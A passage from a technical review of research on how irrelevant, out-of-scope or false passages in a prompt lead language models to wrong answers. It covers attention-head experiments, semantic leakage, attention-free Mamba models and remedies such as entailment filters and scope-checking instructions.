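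Finally, they masked attention in the context-driven prompts, preventing the last position from attending to the passage at layer 17, where the passage's information first arrives, and at layer 24, where most of it arrives. For comparison, they did the same at randomly chosen layers. The table gives average probabilities for Llama-3.

| Layers at which the passage is blocked | Context-based candidate | Query-based candidate |
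|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| 17 and 24 | 13.1% | 14.8% |
| Two random layers below 17 | 20.9% | 8.9% |
| Two random layers above 24 | 21.1% | 12.6% |

Blocking layers 17 and 24 reduced the context-based candidate's probability nearly three times as much as blocking random layers did. In Llama-3, it changed 465 of the 1,000 answers to query-based ones, while 407 remained context-based. The passage can still influence those 407 answers through other layers, or through the question's tokens, which come after the passage and have already attended to it. The same experiment changed 437 answers to query-based ones in Mistral and 470 in Pythia.

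The 465 changed answers can't all be counted as corrections, because a query-based answer is any answer that was in the top ten without the passage, and Llama-3's first choice without a passage was wrong more than half the time. The researchers didn't report accuracy after blocking, or how many answers changed when they blocked random layers. Blocking random layers above 24 also raised the query-based candidate by 4.0 points, about two-thirds of the 6.2-point rise from blocking layers 17 and 24. The experiment therefore shows that these two layers carry much of the passage's influence, but that other layers matter too.

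The opposite experiment had a smaller effect. In the prompts with query-based answers, the researchers blocked the question at layers 17 and 24 and left the passage visible. This changed 225 of the 1,000 answers to context-based ones. Blocking the question at two random lower layers reduced the query-based candidate slightly more (by 9.5 points, compared with 8.4 at layers 17 and 24), which fits the finding that the question's information moves at earlier layers.

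### Other evidence for the mechanism

*The Intrusion Pathway* independently supports some of the steps. When a passage mentions computers, the model's feed-forward layers add associated words to its representation of "computers", even though the question is about something else. The heads that copy a word to the last position carry more than the word itself, including some of its associations. The experiments don't show that these associations arrive intact, as the Honda example would require.

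The kind of answer asked for also affects what the model attends to. *The Intrusion Pathway* studied middle-layer heads that attend to the answer when a passage contains it. When the question asked for a capital, these heads attended strongly to a city name such as "Madrid", even in a sentence that had nothing to do with capitals, but only weakly to unrelated filler.

One of its results seems to conflict with the blocking experiment, but the two can both be true if blocking mainly removes a wrong answer's advantage. Stopping the last position from attending to the passage throughout the middle layers raised the correct answer's logit by at most 0.17. The passages in that test, such as a sentence about computers before a question about Germany's capital, offered no plausible rival answer. *Stochastic Chameleons* selected prompts in which the passage had already produced a strong rival, and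 blocking the passage weakened that rival.

Other work shows that models can transfer meaning separately from wording. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) identifies attention heads that copy whole words as concepts, alongside the heads that copy individual tokens. The concept heads are responsible for translating single words. With the token heads switched off, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated exactly. A concept head could in principle carry "Japanese" from a passage about Honda, but *Stochastic Chameleons* left the study of individual heads to future work.

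The first two causes may also share some components. When Niu and colleagues put a false sentence about Germany's capital before a question about Nigeria's, the entrainment heads promoted "Berlin", the answer that the class "capital" and the feature "Germany" produce together.

### Larger models and ordinary use

The effect persists in larger models. Llama-3 70B's first choice was context-based in 23.8% of about 975,000 prompts, compared with 25.8% for the 8B model. For Pythia, the rate was 32.4% with 12 billion parameters and 33.5% with 6.9 billion. Rewording the questions for Llama-3 8B gave a rate of 23.6%, so the exact phrasing matters little. In one example, the 70B model named Dublin as a twin city of Riga after a sentence that described Diarmuid Martin, who was Archbishop of Dublin, only as a bishop.

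These figures don't necessarily conflict with the finding that contextual entrainment weakens as models grow. Kukreja and colleagues found a decline only for related and false statements, and a slight increase for irrelevant ones, which most of the passages in *Stochastic Chameleons* resemble. There is also reason to expect this second cause to persist in larger models, because a model must have learned who Diarmuid Martin is to answer "Dublin", and larger models have learned more such facts. The evidence at 70 billion parameters is thin, because *Stochastic Chameleons* repeats only the counts and the association test on that model, not the annotation or the internal experiments.

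The design also limits how far the results apply to everyday use. The three main models are base models, trained to continue text. In ordinary text, neighboring sentences usually concern the same subject, so a model that doesn't know a film's language has some reason to guess one that fits the previous sentence. Many of the questions were also too obscure for the models to answer. Without a passage, for example, Llama-3 completed "Alpha Island is a part of the continent of" with "Alpha". Adding a statement about Buddhism in the Indo-Greek Kingdom changed this to "Asia", which is also wrong.

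### Semantic leakage

Chat models show similar behavior on questions that have no correct answer. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the words "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it answered "school bus driver". They call this semantic leakage, an undue influence of a word's meaning on the text that follows. In another completion, a man who likes koalas eats eucalyptus leaves. A third prompt described a woman who got cold feet before speaking and stayed at home a day later with an injury. GPT-4o completed it with a hurt ankle, although "cold feet" is only an idiom.

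To measure leakage, the researchers wrote 109 prompts containing a word such as "koalas" and paired each with a control that lacked the word, such as "His favorite food is". They ran the pairs on 13 GPT and Llama models, and a separate program judged which output in each pair was closer in meaning to the word. The leak rate is the share of pairs in which the prompt containing the word produced the closer output, with ties counted as half. A model with no leakage would score 50%.

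By one measure of similarity, the models' leak rates ranged from 66.8% to 78.1%, and GPT-4o's was 76.9%. If the answers without leakage split evenly, GPT-4o's rate means that about 54% of pairs leaked, not 76.9%. By two other measures, its rate was 70.4% and 85.0%. Human judges gave Llama-3 70B Instruct a rate of 66.7%, somewhat below its automatic scores of 71.2% to 77.3%. GPT-4o also leaked in Chinese and Hebrew.

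Instruction-tuned models leaked more than their base versions in all five Llama pairs, by 1.1 to 8.5 points, although the smallest difference was not statistically significant. Gonen and colleagues suggest that tuning rewards answers that seem specific and informative, and "school bus driver" is more specific than "teacher". In Northeastern University's *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, Terra Blevins, one of the researchers, says that leakage and social bias probably both come from correlations in the training data.

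Different tasks may explain why this seems to contradict Liu and Chu's finding that true statements about another subject harm instruction-tuned models much less than base models. Nothing a tuned model knows conflicts with saying that a person who likes yellow drives a bus, whereas a question about a capital has an answer that the model may know well. Leakage shows that tuned models readily make such associations, but not how often the associations displace a known fact.

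*Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) extended the test to smaller models, running instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the same 109 prompts and on a new set about colors. The smallest model generally leaked least, partly because it tended to ignore the added words. For example, it wrote that a house's owner saw a tree in the yard, whatever color the house was. The 3-billion-parameter model usually had a higher leak rate than the 7-billion one, mostly because it repeated the prompt, for example by putting "tangerine orange" candles on a cake with tangerine orange icing. The leak rate has the same weakness as the annotation in *Stochastic Chameleons*, because it counts copied words along with associated ones.

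*Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) applies the idea to a word the model is told to hide. The model writes a creative text on an unrelated subject, and a second model reads it and tries to pick the secret word from two options. This measures how much the word influences the theme of the text, even when the word never appears.

Instruction tuning can also make models less stable when the passage is meaningless. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a multiple-choice exam, made-up words caused an instability of 3.7 points in the base version of Qwen3.5-9B and 6.3 in the tuned version. For Gemma 4 12B, instability rose from 6.7 points in the base version to 8.4 in the tuned one. Zhang and colleagues point out that copying alone can't explain such changes, because the made-up words share almost nothing with the questions or answers. Class-based misgeneralization can't easily explain them either, since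 a made-up word has no country, color or language.

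## Third cause: the passage weakens support for the right answer

The first two causes make a wrong answer more likely. A passage can also lower the logit of the right answer without suggesting another. For example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, even though it mentions no city.

*The Intrusion Pathway*, the most detailed attempt to explain this drop, starts with the question about Germany and gives the change for each kind of passage.

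| Kind | Text before the question | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Out-of-scope | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Random word | Calculator. | −0.2 |
| Irrelevant, short | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Irrelevant, longer | Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| False | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

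The longer sentence about computers weakens support for the correct answer almost as much as the false statement does. This is only one example, and the average effects are smaller. Gold passages raise the correct answer's logit by 0.5 to 1.0 on average in the five models tested. The small effect of "Calculator" may not be typical either. In Niu and colleagues' published averages for Llama-3.1-8B, a random word lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.2, as much as an irrelevant fact did.

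### A lower logit does not always mean a lost answer

Lowering every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the table also gives the average change in the correct answer's margin over the highest-scoring alternative. Each short passage is a single fact of an unrelated kind, and each long one is an encyclopedia paragraph of about 100 tokens.

| Model | Logit, short | Margin, short | Logit, long | Margin, long |
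|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, a short irrelevant fact lowers the strongest rival's logit almost as much as the correct answer's, so the margin between them shrinks by only 0.28 logits. This divides the odds of the correct answer against its strongest rival by 1.3, while a long paragraph divides them by 3.3. In Qwen2.5-7B, a short irrelevant fact helps the correct answer. By comparison, a sentence about another country's capital cut the correct answer's lead over the lure by about 3 logits. An irrelevant passage is therefore likely to change an answer only where the margin was already small.

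When a passage weakens support for the right answer without strengthening a wrong one, the model may also abstain. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, tested each model only on facts it could already recall, with other information added to the prompt. Models often failed to use those facts, even when the added text was irrelevant. On scientific questions, every model failed to use them in more than 60% of cases.

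Some of the questions needed one fact from the prompt and one from memory. In the paper's example, the prompt includes the fact that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question is about the shape of his birth planet. On biology questions of this type, Llama 3.1-70B replied "unknown" 24% of the time with no added text and 63% of the time with the helpful fact. When the prompt contained both facts, the model almost never replied "unknown". This behavior fits weakened support for the right answer, but we can't identify the mechanism from it.

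### From the passage to the answer position

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual account of how a model recalls a fact. Early feed-forward layers add many related attributes to the last token of the subject, so the position of "Germany" holds information about Berlin, Europe and the German language. Information about the relation, "capital", moves to the last position in the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Attention at that position then extracts the matching attribute, Berlin. An irrelevant passage could interfere at any of these steps.

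An irrelevant passage doesn't seem to stop the feed-forward layers at the subject from retrieving information about it. *The Intrusion Pathway* measured how strongly these layers favored words associated with the subject over words associated with a different one, and adding an irrelevant passage left this measure almost unchanged. The model also still relies on these layers. Canceling their early output at the subject lowered the correct answer's logit by 3.1 to 5.5 without a passage and by 3.1 to 4.6 with one. The model still has the information about a subject such as Germany, but makes less use of it.

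Copying heads carry words from the passage to the answer position. To confirm this, the researchers changed the word that a head received from one position while keeping its attention to that position fixed, and the head's output shifted toward the new word. Some heads blend several words at once, such as "springs", "compress" and "load".

Copying doesn't explain why an irrelevant passage lowers the logit of a correct answer such as "Berlin". When the researchers blocked eight copying heads from attending to the passage, the correct answer's logit rose by 0.1 in Pythia and changed by about 0.01 or less in the other four models.

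The researchers looked for the source of this weakening in the middle third of the layers. Stopping all the attention heads there from attending to the passage had helped little. Replacing the same heads' outputs at the answer position with their outputs from a run without the passage worked much better, restoring 41% to 90% of the right answer's lost logit in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen2.5-7B, short passages caused no loss, and the replacement didn't restore the loss caused by long ones.

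These two results are compatible because the question comes after the passage. The question's tokens and the answer position have already attended to the passage in earlier layers, so by the middle layers a head can receive altered information without attending to the passage itself. Restoring the outputs removes this indirect influence too, but it also removes helpful influence. With a gold passage in the prompt, the same replacement canceled 33% to 87% of the passage's benefit.

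### Heads that stop supporting the answer

To find the heads involved, the researchers gave each one a score. A head's support for a word is the amount by which its output directly raises that word's logit. The score combines the loss of support with attention to the passage:

intrusion score = average over questions of (attention to the passage × loss of support for the correct answer)

The loss counts as zero when support rises. A head that gives 0.3 of its attention to the passage, and whose support for "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.1, scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 on that question. A head that gives none of its attention to the passage scores zero, however much support it loses. The twenty heads with the highest scores are the intrusion heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, 17 of them are in the last third of the layers.

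For most of the detailed analysis, the researchers used a second set of twenty heads, chosen after excluding those best at using helpful evidence. A short irrelevant passage attracts between 0.09 and 0.25 of these heads' attention. In some models, little of that attention comes from the question. In Llama, 0.08 of the 0.09 comes from the start of the prompt, where heads tend to place attention whatever the text contains. In Qwen and GPT-2 XL, the words that state the relation, such as "capital", also lose about 0.09.

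A head's output is a sum of what it takes from each position, so the researchers could split it:

head's output = part taken from the passage + part taken from everywhere else

If the heads treated "Computers" as evidence against "Berlin", the loss of support would appear in the part taken from the passage. The table shows where the loss appears, giving the average change in support summed over the twenty heads.

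| Model | Total | From the passage | From the subject | From the relation | From the answer position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.25 | +0.07 | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.33 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.66 | 0.00 | −0.28 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| GPT-2 XL | −2.95 | −0.04 | −1.08 | −1.41 | −0.37 |

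The part of the heads' output taken from the passage accounts for 32% to 94% of their increased support for the passage's own words, but it hardly opposes the correct answer in any model. Nearly all the lost support for "Berlin" comes from the rest of the output. The researchers describe this loss as a weaker contribution from the question.

That description fits Pythia and GPT-2 XL, where the subject and the relation account for most of the loss. In the other three models, the largest loss comes from the answer position. This is the last word of the question, but by the later layers it also holds what earlier components have added. Its weaker contribution may therefore result from earlier damage. In Llama and Mistral, the heads take slightly more support from the subject than before.

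In Llama, the heads' direct loss is also tiny, 0.06 logits out of an average fall of 1.45. Heads can also have effects through later layers, so a better test is to restore their outputs and run the remaining layers. Replacing the outputs of the twenty highest-scoring heads with those from a run without the passage recovered 24% of the fall after short passages and 23% after long ones. Doing the same with twenty random heads recovered at most 2%. The intrusion heads therefore matter, but about three-quarters of the fall remains unexplained.

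Much of the effect may not depend on what the passage contains. When passages were compared with neutral filler, only long ones in Qwen and GPT-2 XL still clearly reduced support in the selected heads. If almost any added text somewhat weakens support for the right answer, that could help explain why made-up words do harm.

Copying and loss of support happen in the same run, but the researchers found no sign that one causes the other. They tested whether copied words reach the answer position and then draw the intrusion heads toward the passage, as the name "pathway" suggests. Removing the copying heads' influence on where the intrusion heads attend changed the log-probability of the correct answer by no more than 0.005.

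### Masking about ten heads

The practical test was to stop a few intrusion heads from attending to added text when the model produces its answer. Attention shares have to sum to one, so blocking the passage also strengthens everything else the head attends to:

masked output = part taken from everywhere else ÷ (1 − attention to the passage)

A head that gave 0.2 of its attention to the passage loses that part of its output, and the rest grows by a quarter.

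The researchers used factual questions to choose about ten heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, again leaving out heads that retrieve evidence. They then masked the same heads in four other tasks. GSM-DC and GSM-IC contain school mathematics problems with irrelevant statements. HotpotQA asks questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and PubMedQA about medical abstracts, and the researchers added unhelpful texts of the same type to each. The table gives the share of lost accuracy that each intervention recovered.

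| Task | Ten heads masked | Twenty heads masked | Clean state restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 28.8% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 27.8% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 29.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 35.9% | 99.3% |
| Mean | 56.9% | 30.5% | 97.6% |

Masking ten heads recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. Masking the twenty highest-scoring heads recovered only about half as much, probably because some of them also retrieve useful evidence. The choice of heads carries over well between tasks, since repeating the search on each task separately found at least nine of the same ten.

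These figures are weak evidence about facts recalled from memory, because all four tasks put the necessary information in the prompt. On simple factual questions, masking ten heads in Llama raised the correct answer's logit by 0.009 after short irrelevant passages and 0.015 after long ones, less than 1% of the average fall in each case. In the instruction-tuned version of Llama, masking slightly lowered the logit after long passages.

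The gains on HotpotQA are also erratic. With four added paragraphs, masking ten heads changed accuracy by between −4 and +4 points in the four models. With six, it raised accuracy by 18 to 34 points. This may be because the masked and unmasked runs used different questions. Every unmasked score on HotpotQA and PubMedQA is a multiple of 2%, as a 50-question test would produce, but many of the masked scores are not. For PubMedQA, a second summary in the same paper gives recovery as 45.3% instead of 63.3%. The 57% average is therefore a rough figure.

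### Why restoring the clean state is not a remedy

The last column of the table comes from a much stronger intervention. The researchers ran each problem without the distracting text, saved the residual stream at the answer position near the end of the network, and copied it into the run with the distracting text. They repeated this for every token of the answer. On average, this restored 97.6% of the lost accuracy.

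Getting the clean state requires knowing which text is distracting and running the model without it. That run already gives the clean answer, so copying its internal state into the distracted run is useful only for finding where the damage is.

Even as a diagnosis, it is less informative than the percentage suggests. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers replaced the state when only two of the 32 layers were left to run, and by then the state already largely determines the next token. The final layers can still attend to the distracting text, so a high recovery shows that they do little further damage, but not how the damage arose.

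After short irrelevant passages in Llama, restoring both attention and feed-forward outputs at the answer position recovered 6% of the lost logit when done in the first third of the layers and 67% when done in the middle third. Most of the damage at that position therefore appears after the early layers.

Some models did better with the copied state than they had without any distraction. On a version of GSM-IC that scores only the first token of the answer, Llama-3.1-70B got 65.6% with the copied state and 57.8% on the clean problems. The researchers suggest that the final layers combine the clean state with useful information that remains at other positions.

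### Overlap with other heads

None of the twenty intrusion heads in Llama-3.1-8B is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. This is weak evidence that the two groups are separate, since twenty randomly chosen heads would also miss all 36 about half the time. Longer lists of intrusion heads overlap with the entrainment heads slightly more than chance predicts, with 5 shared heads in the top 100 against an expected 3.5. Depth is better evidence that the groups differ, since 17 of the 20 intrusion heads are in the last third of the network, compared with only 3 of the 36 entrainment heads.

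Intrusion heads overlap much more with the heads that use helpful evidence. The two top-twenty lists share three to six heads, depending on the model, while two random lists in Llama would share about 0.4 on average. Excluding the shared heads makes masking safer. With a gold passage in the prompt, masking the selected intrusion heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by at most 0.024. Masking heads that retrieve evidence but aren't intrusion heads lowered it by 0.075 to 0.189.

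A real prompt may contain both an irrelevant passage and a gold one. In tests with the irrelevant passage first, blocking both passages in the selected heads made the correct answer less likely in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. Blocking only the irrelevant passage requires knowing in advance where it begins and ends.

### Models without attention

If attention carries the passage's influence, a model without attention should respond differently to the same text. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tested this by comparing Pythia, a family of models that use attention, with Mamba, a family that does not. Mamba goes through the text one token at a time and keeps a running state of fixed size. In simplified form, each layer computes

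new state = retained share of the old state + new information from the current token

Each token affects how much of the old state the layer keeps and how much it adds, so the model can in principle keep useful words and discard others. Unlike an attention head, the layer can't retrieve a word it didn't store.

Both families were trained on the same text, split into the same tokens, so Sadi, Tasin and Naeem could form five pairs of similar size, from about 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their questions covered 111 facts, including capitals, currencies and who wrote well-known books. They asked each question once on its own and six times after a list of unrelated true statements with one false answer planted among them. The list had 9 or 31 lines, with the false answer first, in the middle or last.

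The table gives Pythia's result first in each cell and leaves out the smallest pair, which often couldn't use a planted line at all.

| Pair (Pythia / Mamba) | Facts known without text, of 111 | False answer repeated, 9 lines | False answer repeated, 31 lines | Repeated on facts both knew, 31 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 99% / 78% | 95% / 51% | 92% / 32% |
| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 99% / 92% | 97% / 71% | 94% / 51% |
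| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 98% / 26% | 96% / 29% | 97% / 26% |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 100% / 94% | 96% / 76% | 95% / 75% |

The last column is closest to a lure rate because it covers only facts that both models had answered correctly without the text. Mamba repeated the false answer less often in every pair, but the gap shows no clear trend with model size. When the larger Mamba models didn't repeat the false answer, they mostly gave the correct one.

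On a separate test of recall, the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and Pythia models each answered 3 of 200 difficult trivia questions correctly. These scores are too close to zero to show whether attention matters for recall. Of the 111 easier facts, Mamba recalled more than Pythia in every pair. At the second-smallest size in the table, Mamba recalled 97 and Pythia 27.

Recalling facts evidently doesn't require attention. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) found that Mamba, which doesn't use attention, depends heavily on early and middle layers at the last token of the subject, much as GPT models do.

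### Resistance or poor reading

The instructions complicate the comparison. Each prompt told the model to answer using only the text, and the question began "According to the text", so a model that answered "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia was following the prompt. Pythia's high rates therefore partly reflect its following instructions, and Mamba's correct answers may partly reflect failures to follow them or to find the planted line.

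Sadi and colleagues tested whether the models could find a planted line by giving them true answers to questions that a model had missed without text. With 31 lines, Mamba-790M gave the planted answer on 14 of 14 such facts and Mamba-2.8B on 7 of 8. The evidence is much weaker for Mamba-1.4B, which resisted the false answers most, because it had only six unknown facts and got four right. They acknowledge that a model might find a planted line less reliably when the line competes with a remembered fact.

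Other work makes weak reading a plausible explanation. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave Mamba models a name and then a phonebook, so the input specified from the start which number to keep. The models still often lost it. Marking the right entry with the word "target" more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks. Without the mark, Mamba needed nearly ten layers to represent which entry was relevant, and by then it had passed some of the layers that should have stored the number. The Pythia comparison was harder still because the question came after the text, so the model had to store the planted line before anything indicated that it would matter.

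The weakness also persists in larger models. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters. Those without standard attention could match or beat attention-based ones on tests of knowledge, but they couldn't reliably retrieve a birth year from a few short statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens.

Reading failures alone don't easily explain why Mamba's response depends on the type of fact. On the longer lists, the Mamba models repeated 35% of false authors and 37% of false chemical symbols, but 67% of false capitals. Sadi and colleagues point out that authors and symbols are strongly associated with their subjects in ordinary text, as Jane Austen is with *Pride and Prejudice*. A strongly remembered answer therefore seems to compete with the planted one, more successfully in Mamba than in Pythia.

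*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier comparison, found that some models without attention relied more on the prompt. It ran 20 tests of hallucination on many models and found no overall advantage for models with or without attention. One test asks for an unusual ending to a well-known proverb, so the model has to set aside the ending it remembers. FalconMamba, which has no attention, scored 58.8, while the attention-based Falcon scored 38.9. These two models were also trained differently, so this is weaker evidence about attention than the Pythia and Mamba pairs.

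Models much larger than Pythia also follow false statements. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put one false sentence before each of 450 questions, with no instruction to rely on it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the sentence 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. When the models gave their own answer first and were then shown the false sentence as a new source, the rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

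The Mamba results show that a model can adopt a false answer without attention, since Mamba-2.8B did so on three-quarters of the facts that it and Pythia both knew. They also show that a model's design affects how often this happens. Attention alone may not explain the difference, because Pythia and Mamba also differ in other parts of their layers and in some training settings. The results also don't test the intrusion heads' effect, because every planted statement, true or false, answered the question. A direct test would put "Computers are useful" before the question about Germany in both model families and compare the logit of "Berlin".

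Hybrid models, which combine a few attention layers with many layers that keep a running state, are harder to predict. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that the running-state layers in such models help construct the query that the attention layers use to search the text. Both kinds of layer are therefore involved in retrieval, so replacing most of a model's attention layers with running-state layers may not give it the resistance seen in Mamba.

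## Preventing context-induced false answers

Most people who use a language model control only the text in the prompt, the instructions that go with it, and whether to ask a question more than once. Someone who runs an open-weight model can also change how it picks each token, train it further or alter its attention heads. Each of these methods can prevent some context-induced false answers, but usually takes more time or reduces the number of correct answers.

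Larger commercial models need remedies too. *When RAG Fails to Equalize* includes a set of questions about when public companies were founded. On one group of these questions, GPT-5 was right 58% of the time on its own, but adding irrelevant text made half of its correct answers wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 57% of its correct answers on a group where it had been right 51% of the time. Some of these correct answers were probably lucky guesses. The paper tests no remedy, and researchers have tried most of the remedies below only on older or smaller models.

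### Filtering the passages

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, tested a filter based on an entailment model, a small model that judges whether one text follows from another. It works in three steps:

1. The language model answers the question once without the passage and once with it.
2. The entailment model reads the passage, the question and the second answer, and estimates the probability that the passage supports that answer.
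3. If the probability is at least 0.5, the system keeps the second answer. Otherwise it keeps the first.

In one example, Llama-2-13B was asked who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. It correctly named Steve Burton without a passage, but answered wrongly when given one about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett. The passage doesn't support the new answer, so the filter should restore the original one.

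Random passages lowered the model's accuracy by more than 10 points on average. The filter prevented this loss but also discarded some useful passages. For each of several datasets, Yoran and colleagues examined 25 cases in which a passage had led to the right answer but got a low entailment score. In about half, the entailment model was wrong. In at least a third of the others, the answer was right but didn't follow directly from the passage, probably because the language model had combined the passage with information from its training.

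In principle, this filter can catch wrong answers drawn from out-of-scope passages. For example, a sentence about California's minimum wage in 2016 doesn't support the answer "$10" for 2015. But the filter would keep a wrong answer drawn from a false passage, because the passage supports it.

*Sieve and Sage* (Won, An and Lee, 2026) describes a later system that screens retrieved documents before the main model runs. A small classifier is trained to read the question with its documents and detect whether any of them is misleading. If one is, the system abstains without running the main model. Otherwise the main model, which has eight billion parameters, answers the question or abstains if the documents lack the answer. The main model has about 54 times as many parameters as the classifier, so screening takes little compute by comparison.

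On 491 medical questions, this system gave 140 wrong answers, compared with 319 from an earlier model trained to abstain. It was also faster, taking 323 milliseconds per question instead of 502. When the documents contained the answer and nothing misleading, it attempted 86% of the questions, down from 91%, and answered 46% of those correctly, down from 51%.

A system that abstains because of one misleading document also discards any useful ones retrieved with it. Won and colleagues therefore tried removing each of the top five documents in turn, rerunning the classifier and passing the cleaned set to the main model. On the questions the classifier had flagged, accuracy rose from 25% to 87% in one dataset and from 38% to 94% in another. Real search results may be harder to clean, because the researchers had planted most of the misleading documents, always alongside one that held the answer.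 The system also never answers from memory, so it is supposed to abstain when no document contains the answer, even if the main model could answer correctly without one.

### Checking entity, date and place

The most direct way to check whether a passage is out of scope is to compare its entity, date and place with those in the question. Wang and colleagues used a prompt that could serve as this check when they tested whether models notice a mismatch.

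A system could run this check first, drop every passage that the model judges inapplicable, and then ask the question without it. An estimate from the published counts for the 200-question sample is that, on questions the models answered correctly without a passage, the average lure rate after out-of-scope passages would fall from 27.7% to 14.2%, and at least 70% of the answers would stay correct. No gold passage would be dropped, because every model judged all 200 applicable.

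The result depends heavily on which model checks the passages. Llama-3.1-8B rejected only 65 of the 200 out-of-scope passages, while Gemma-3-12B rejected 194. If Gemma screened the passages for all six models, only six of these would get through, so no model could choose the lure on more than about 8% of the questions it knew. The system has to remove a rejected passage rather than just label it, because models still chose the lure on a fifth of the questions where they had recognized the mismatch.

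Nobody has run this combined system on *MisleadQA*. Real documents would be harder to check, since a web page may give the relevant year only in its title or not at all. The check also doesn't catch false passages, which have the right entity, date and place but the wrong value.

### Telling the model which passages to use

Wang and colleagues also tested instructing the model to answer only from passages that apply to the exact entity, time, population and conditions in the question, and not to correct those passages from outside knowledge. If the applicable passages give no answer, or conflict in a way the model can't resolve, it should choose "Insufficient information". This method requires no extra step. The table gives averages over the six models.

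| Passages in the prompt | Instruction | Correct | Lure | Abstained | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope | No | 56.8% | 29.3% | 12.2% | 1.7% |
| Out-of-scope | Yes | 7.0% | 15.1% | 77.9% | 0.1% |
| False | No | 17.9% | 75.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| False | Yes | 13.9% | 69.4% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Gold | No | 98.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Gold | Yes | 91.3% | 3.1% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
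| Gold and out-of-scope | No | 98.8% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Gold and out-of-scope | Yes | 93.8% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Gold and false | No | 77.1% | 21.0% | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Gold and false | Yes | 42.3% | 12.6% | 44.5% | 0.7% |

When the only passage is out of scope, the instruction halves the lure rate but eliminates nearly all the correct answers. The models mostly follow the instruction and abstain because no passage applies, even though they had answered all of these questions correctly without a passage.

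Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a lured answer costs c, the average score is

score = share correct − c × lure rate

Without the instruction, the score is 0.568 − 0.293c. With it, the score is 0.070 − 0.151c. The two are equal when

c = (56.84 − 6.99) ÷ (29.26 − 15.06) ≈ 3.5

The instruction is therefore worthwhile only if a lured answer does more than 3.5 times as much harm as a correct answer does good. A wrong answer may be that harmful when the question is about a drug dose, but probably not when it is trivia. The threshold also varies between models, from about 1.7 for OLMo-2-13B, which had few correct answers to lose, to 6.9 for Gemma-3-12B, which chose fewer lures to begin with. It would be lower on questions the model can't answer alone, because abstaining on them loses few correct answers.

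When the prompt contains only a gold passage, the instruction does harm whatever the penalty for wrong answers, because it lowers accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3% and raises wrong answers from about 1% to 8%. Most of the drop in accuracy comes from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which scored 78% and 81% with the instruction. The other four models scored at least 93%.

A deployed system receives a mixture of passages. Suppose half of its prompts contain a gold passage, half contain an out-of-scope one, and all wrong answers are equally harmful. The threshold then rises to about 6.3. If more than about 70% of the prompts contain a gold passage, the instruction is never worthwhile. These figures are rough because the gold-passage results cover all 959 questions, while the out-of-scope results cover only those each model could already answer correctly.

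The instruction barely helps with false passages because it forbids the model from correcting them. When a gold passage contradicts a false one, the instruction reduces the lure rate by 8 points and the share of correct answers by 35 points, so the threshold is about 4.1.

The ban on outside knowledge probably causes much of the damage. Telling the model to ignore passages that don't apply and answer from memory might keep more of the correct answers, but Wang and colleagues changed all the requirements at once and didn't test that version.

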